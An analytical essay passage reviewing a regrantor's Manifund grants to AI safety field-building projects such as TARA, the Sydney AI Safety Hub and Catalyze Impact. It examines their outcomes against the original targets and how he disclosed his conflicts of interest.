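The first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with a teaching assistant working remotely. TARA's organisers reported the results in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. They announced the course only about seven weeks before it started, had 46 applicants and accepted 21. Participants paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. Nineteen did, a completion rate of 90% against a target of 80%.

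TARA spent A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. At the exchange rate implied by the original budget, that is about US$586, near the top of Kidd's range even though the rooms were free. Most of the costs were fixed, so the four unfilled places raised the cost per participant. The figure excludes the organisers' time, which they volunteered or covered with other grants.

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
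| Participants | 25 | 21 |
| Completion | 80% or more | 90% (19 of 21) |
| AI safety roles within 12 months | More than 50% | 60% (9 of 15 tracked), counting fellowships as well as roles |

TARA may have met its target, but the figures in the last row aren't enough to confirm it. After six months, TARA reported that 29% had moved into AI safety roles, 29% had won further competitive fellowships, and two pieces of project work had been published. The one-year figure comes from Broeren (2026), in *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes*. It combines roles with fellowships, which the original target didn't, and omits four of the 19 graduates. If none of those four found a role or fellowship, the rate falls to 47%.

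They also can't show how many graduates would have found such work anyway. On average, participants put their chances of finishing the ARENA material alone at 42%, which suggests the Saturday sessions helped. A better test would be to find out what happened to the 25 applicants TARA turned away. Some of TARA's publicity also overstates the survey results. In the organisers' report, 15 of 19 graduates (79%) were more motivated to work in AI safety, but a later announcement puts the figure at 89%.

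Still, Kidd helped start a course for under $15,000, and it has since grown. TARA accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026 and was considering 12 cities for the second, from Auckland to Delhi. Broeren, who took the 2025 course, now helps run it.

### The Sydney AI Safety Hub

Soon after the TARA grant, Kidd paid for two months of office space in Sydney. In *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, Kyriacos sought funding for eight desks at the University of Sydney's Knowledge Hub, which already housed two AI safety organisations and had offered to cover half the running costs. A full year would cost $31,002, but he asked for $5,167 to hold the space through March and April 2025 while two larger funders considered his applications.

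Kidd argued that shared offices have a good record of producing new organisations. He cited METR, which tests what AI models can do and grew out of a Berkeley office, and Apollo Research, which started in the London office that became LISA, a shared workspace he co-founded. He also thought Australia might help broker international AI treaties, and that people working at the hub could support the government if it set up an AI safety institute.

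His main doubt was whether Sydney had enough strong researchers or new organisations to fill the space. He knew of no dedicated AI safety group at the university, and its computer science department ranked only 69th in the world. He hoped TARA would supply some people. For both grants he noted that Australians can easily get visas for Britain and the United States. That makes it more useful to train them, but it weakens the case for the hub because the best of them may leave.

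The hub opened in March 2025, just as the organisation behind it, AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, was running out of money. Kyriacos wrote in *Year 2 Funding Proposal* that without new funding within two months, the organisation would have to rely on volunteers. The office stayed open under new management and is now the Sydney AI Safety Space, which Broeren and Hunter Jay run as volunteers. Kidd had written that he would be surprised if nobody funded the full year. According to Manifund's *Sydney AI Safety Space FY27*, the office received $38,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in June 2025, more than the full year's rent Kyriacos had first requested, and another $10,000 from an individual donor a year later.

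The funding is still not permanent. In 2026 the organisers were looking for at least $20,000 to stay open until July 2027. Membership had grown from 10 in June 2025 to 17 in April 2026, so there was demand for desks in Sydney, but the organisers list an exodus to San Francisco among the main risks.

Three researchers who had been working independently at the office also formed Lyptus Research, which is something like the organisations Kidd had in mind. It measures the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete. Jay, who is on the Lyptus board, thinks the office deserves some of the credit. The three might have met anyway in such a small community, but sharing an office must have made it easier. Only a little of the credit belongs to Kidd's $5,167 grant, since later donors funded the office for most of the time they worked there. The grant probably helped mainly by keeping the space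 available until those donors arrived.

The Sydney space also hosted a hackathon for Apart Research. Kidd gave Apart $5,000 from his first budget to expand its research programmes internationally, and another $10,000 during its funding crisis in 2025. In 2026 he made two more field-building grants, $1,609 to AI Safety Nepal and $5,000 to a technical training programme at BASE Research.

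## Conflicts of interest and how he handled them

Kidd often gives money to people he already knows. He was an unpaid adviser to the organisation behind TARA and the Sydney hub, and MATS alumni founded or co-founded Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and Athena. Ties like these are conflicts of interest because they could bias a funder's judgement. Kidd publicly disclosed several of his conflicts, sometimes at length. He was less thorough about grants to MATS alumni, whose success also helps MATS.

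### What Manifund and other funders require

Manifund mostly leaves regrantors to handle their own conflicts of interest. They may even give to their own projects, although Manifund promises to look at those grants more closely before paying out. Its rules have no separate procedure for grants to a friend, a former student or an organisation the regrantor advises. Those grants go through the ordinary check, in which staff can veto a grant but usually defer to the regrantor.

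Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, doesn't forbid such grants either. It argued in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that turning down everyone its staff knew would mean missing some of its best opportunities. Instead, staff had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people who approved grants took them into account. Now called Coefficient Giving, it requires staff who investigate grants to list their relationships, including close friends, former employers and professional mentors or mentees, and to update the list at least once a year.

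The main difference is that Kidd both investigates and approves his grants, whereas Open Philanthropy's investigators needed someone else's approval. However, he publishes his conflict statements, while Open Philanthropy's policy only required staff to tell colleagues about their conflicts.

### Catalyze Impact

Kidd made his fullest disclosure with the last grant from his first budget. In Catalyze Impact's Manifund proposal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, Alexandra Bos and two colleagues asked for money to help people found new AI safety organisations. They wanted to bring up to 20 researchers and entrepreneurs together for three months, help them find co-founders, teach them to run an organisation and introduce them to funders. They argued that the field had too few jobs for its researchers and that existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to create enough. The full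 programme would cost $635,000.

Kidd asked what $5,000 to $10,000 would do. Bos replied that about $5,000 would keep the team going for another month, so Kidd gave $15,000, which was all he had left and enough for three months. He thought this was more than enough time to get money from a larger donor and plan a small trial. The transactions on Bos's Manifund profile show that other donors on the site added only $977.

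At MATS, Kidd had met many people who wanted to found organisations but had no business experience and few potential co-founders. He thought new organisations would give trained researchers somewhere to work and let the field try more neglected ideas. He knew Kay Kozaronek, one of the team, fairly well from MATS, and he saw nobody else preparing to run an AI safety incubator.

Kidd doubted that there were enough strong researchers to start many viable organisations right away, and he worried that some of the new organisations might do more for AI capabilities than for safety. He also thought that Bos and Kozaronek had little experience of building organisations, and that nobody on the core team had much experience of AI safety grantmaking. He advised them to start with a small trial and recruit another adviser with grantmaking experience. But part of his answer to the team's inexperience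 in grantmaking was that he was on the advisory board himself and knew how to select applicants. This is a fair point, since MATS selects applicants twice a year. His own involvement also made the project look better to him, though, so a second decision-maker would have been useful.

Kidd declared that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and would not accept payment for the role. He noted that Kozaronek had been in MATS and that many of the incubator's participants would probably be MATS alumni too. He explained that MATS aims to help create new organisations and that "funders may assess MATS' impact on the basis of alumni achievements". Catalyze also hoped to hold the programme at LISA, where Kidd was a co-founder and board member. LISA did not pay him, but he wrote that he obviously wanted it to succeed.

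He left out some weaker ties. Kidd counted it in Kozaronek's favour that he had co-founded Cadenza Labs, but didn't mention his own recent grant to Cadenza. Catalyze's board included another former MATS participant, Magdalena Wache, and Stan van Wingerden of Timaeus. Timaeus, Cadenza and Catalyze together received $40,000 of Kidd's first $50,000. Readers could work this out from the project pages, but probably few did.

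By mid-2024 Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000, enough for a smaller version of the programme. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025, after which Catalyze introduced the eleven participating organisations. It also thanked the staff at LISA's offices, so Kidd's declared tie to LISA turned out to be relevant. Bos reported that the Manifund money had mainly paid for salaries and runway before the pilot had funding, as Kidd had intended.

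Bos picked out three of the eleven as promising. Luthien, which builds practical tools for limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do, had raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's network of funders. Coordinal Research had raised $110,000, and Wiser Human, which models threats from AI agents, had raised $15,000. Participants estimated that the programme had helped them found their organisations about 11 months earlier on average. That is a lot for a three-month programme, and they could only guess how they would have done without it.

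Catalyze Impact had set firmer targets in its original proposal. It aimed for at least 30% of the organisations to raise more than $1 million within a year, and for 60% of participants to find a co-founder they were still working with four months after the programme. Bos's report included no figure for either target, though it was too early to judge the first.

In April 2025, soon after the pilot, Kidd gave $20,000 to Luthien and $10,000 to Coordinal. Luthien's founder and both of Coordinal's founders were MATS alumni. Kidd had advised the incubator, Catalyze, and paid for some of its early costs before funding these two organisations that came out of it. His later grants therefore can't count as independent evidence that Catalyze was working as he had hoped, although he would find good grantees there if it was.

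### MATS alumni and MATS's own record

When Kidd funded Timaeus a few months before Catalyze, he mentioned that Hoogland had been in MATS but wrote, "I do not believe that this constitutes a conflict of interest." His reasoning about Catalyze applies to Timaeus at least as well. Catalyze could improve MATS's record only if alumni joined it and then did well, whereas Timaeus already had an alumnus in charge. MATS has since listed Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and Athena as alumni-founded organisations on its Manifund fundraising page. While raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd wrote that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had founded AI safety organisations or teams, and gave Apollo and Timaeus as his two examples.

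His original view has some merit. By his count, 80% of those alumni work on AI safety, so treating every alumnus as a conflict would cover a good part of the field. MATS and donors also both want alumni to do good work, but their interests can differ. MATS can still count an organisation that achieves little among those its alumni founded, while a donor might prefer that it close. This is a reason to disclose the conflict, though not to refuse a $20,000 grant.

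Kidd may have thought about the problem more carefully by the time he funded Catalyze, but his later conflict statements are uneven. An April 2025 copy of his profile lists 31 payments to projects, worth $238,367. His comments on that page include conflict statements for only eight of them, worth $122,568. He declared a conflict for three of the eight (Catalyze, TARA and the Sydney hub) and said he saw none for the other five. Most of the payments without a statement were small, but several went to MATS alumni.

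| Grant | Kidd's tie | His statement, as of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, $20,000 | Founder had been in MATS | Mentioned the tie, saw no conflict |
| Cadenza Labs, $5,000 | Four MATS alumni | None |
| Catalyze Impact, $15,000 | Adviser; links through MATS and LISA | Declared |
| PIBBSS, $25,000 | Runs a similar programme to MATS | Saw no conflict |
| Athena, $8,000 | Founder had been in MATS | None |
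| TARA, $14,901 | Adviser to the parent organisation | Declared |
| Sydney AI Safety Hub, $5,167 | Adviser to the parent organisation | Declared |
| Luthien, $20,000 | Founder had been in MATS; came through Catalyze | None |

Kidd had made the Luthien grant only three days earlier, so he may have explained it later. But he had plenty of time to add a line about Cadenza or Athena.

### Grants to an organisation he advised and to a peer

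Kidd's conflict-of-interest statements for the two Australian grants were nearly identical. Besides his unpaid advisory role, he mentioned that he was an Australian citizen with personal and professional ties to the country's AI safety and effective altruism communities. He also mentioned that Kyriacos had recently invited him to speak, unpaid, at a careers conference, and that he had received travel and accommodation funding for speaking at other Australian events.

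He was as open about this as anyone could reasonably ask, but he also funded both projects in full. He had his reasons, but if another donor had paid a share, someone without his ties would also have judged the projects worth funding.

Favouritism is less of a worry with PIBBSS. It and MATS both recruit people for research programmes and both took money from Open Philanthropy, so if anything Kidd was helping a competitor. His advice to avoid mainstream interpretability is harder to classify, because MATS also supports that subject and the two programmes would have overlapped less if PIBBSS had followed his advice. There is no sign that he was protecting MATS, though. He declared no conflict, but he compared the two programmes openly in his rationale, so readers could see his position.

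### An offer to help pay for an evaluation

In late 2024, Mikolaj Kniejski proposed *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, a project to estimate how much AI safety organisations achieve for the money they receive. For $500 he would compile public data on papers, citations and grants. For $2,000 he would also publish a searchable database and ask organisations for figures on the people they had helped. For $3,000 he would do the work more thoroughly.

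Kidd knew of very little public analysis of this kind and wanted more, but such an evaluation could easily cover MATS, LISA and many of his grantees. He listed his positions at MATS and LISA and his advisory roles with Catalyze and the Australian group, and said he often worked from FAR Labs. He also wrote that the success of the projects he funded would probably influence whether he remained a regrantor. That incentive affects every grant he makes, but he doesn't seem to have mentioned it in his other conflict statements.

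Kidd offered only part of the money, to leave room for other donors and to reduce his conflict. He also asked Kniejski to publish the key results in a database and a post, where others could spot discrepancies, and to name any funders with conflicts, including Kidd. The public database was probably a better safeguard than the smaller grant. An evaluator who hopes for more grants has a reason to favor a regrantor whether he received $500 or $3,000, but favoring him is harder when anyone can check the evaluator's figures.

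Kidd's offer was never paid, so nobody saw how well this would work. About two months later Kniejski turned the money down, saying he didn't need it and it could do more good elsewhere. Austin Chen of Manifund then set the proposal to expire and return the offers to the donors. The page is now marked "Not funded", with $0 raised, so Kidd's ledger has no such payment.

Chen had doubted whether Kniejski was well placed to do the work but still wanted it done. He was most interested in an analysis of Manifund itself, then in a comparison of well-regarded organisations, including MATS. Kniejski had found only four existing estimates, and one was MATS's assessment of itself.

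### Donations to MATS

Kidd also raises money for MATS on Manifund. His account received $290,323 for it, 79% of which came from two donations: $150,000 in 2023 and $80,000 in 2024. Manifund's rules allowed him to add money from his regranting budget, but his ledger has no such payment.

At least two other regrantors did give to MATS, and both had close ties to it. One was Evan Hubinger, whose grant Manifund later called "less exciting to us than grants to his own MATS mentees", because the mentees had less money and were less visible. Manifund was worried about MATS's size, not Hubinger's connection to it. He had been involved since the programme began, when *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) introduced it as a trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The other was Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, who described his gift as a token donation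 because MATS was too large a funding opportunity for the donation scheme he was using.

Tristan Hume, one of three regrantors whom Manifund credits with funding Apollo in 2023, praised MATS on the fundraising page, but his comment doesn't show whether he donated. The ledger lists amounts without names, so it is unclear who gave the $150,000 or whether it came from a regrantor.

Hubinger gave money to Kidd's programme, and Kidd followed Hubinger in funding Hoogland, whom Hubinger had mentored there. Nothing suggests that they had an arrangement, and both had good reasons to think well of Hoogland. But the overlap shows how few people were involved in some of these decisions.

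Manifund donations mattered to MATS at first, when according to Kidd they paid for 8.5 additional places in the winter 2023–24 programme, but they matter far less now. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $10,400 from Manifund in 2025, compared with more than $15 million from Coefficient Giving. MATS now gains much more from having a strong alumni record to show a funder of that size than from anything other regrantors are likely to give it.

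### Private knowledge and public scrutiny

Manifund sees close ties as part of the point of regranting. Richardson calls Hubinger's support for Timaeus "the sweet spot for regranting" because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other donors didn't. Under Coefficient Giving's policy, an investigator would have to list a former mentee as a possible conflict. Both views make sense, because Kidd learned what he knew about Hoogland and Kozaronek by running MATS, which also gave him a reason to want them to succeed. If Manifund had barred him from funding alumni, he couldn't have supported Timaeus.

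A regrantor who relies on private knowledge will tend to favour people he has already met, however honest he is. Someone MATS rejected may be just as good, but Kidd will usually know less about them. Manifund's open proposals help, and Kidd has funded plenty of people with no obvious connection to MATS. But he publishes only the grants he makes, so outsiders can't compare them with the proposals he turned down.

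Outsiders also depend on Kidd to report his own ties, and disclosure has little effect unless someone acts on it. Nobody replied on the Catalyze page to his long conflict-of-interest statement, though Manifund's staff may have considered it privately.

Other regrantors have also disclosed conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and mentioned that her employer was working with Lightcone at the time, according to Manifund's dashboard. Thomas Larsen added a conflict note to his $10,000 donation to Lightcone.

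Some of the public record has also disappeared. In 2024 Kidd gave $20,000 to a project called "AI Policy Breakthroughs — Empowering Insiders", which his profile now lists only as "Project deleted". The April 2025 copy still had the title, but no rationale from Kidd. A second payment, $10,000 in mid-2026, has no project name. The two payments make up about 6% of the money he has regranted.

Manifund says it publishes the recipient, description and size of every grant, along with the regrantor's reasons, and recommends other funders for grants that need to stay private. The applicant may have removed the page, and people working inside government could have good reasons to avoid publicity. But without knowing the recipient or Kidd's reasons, donors can't tell whether he had a conflict of interest in either grant.
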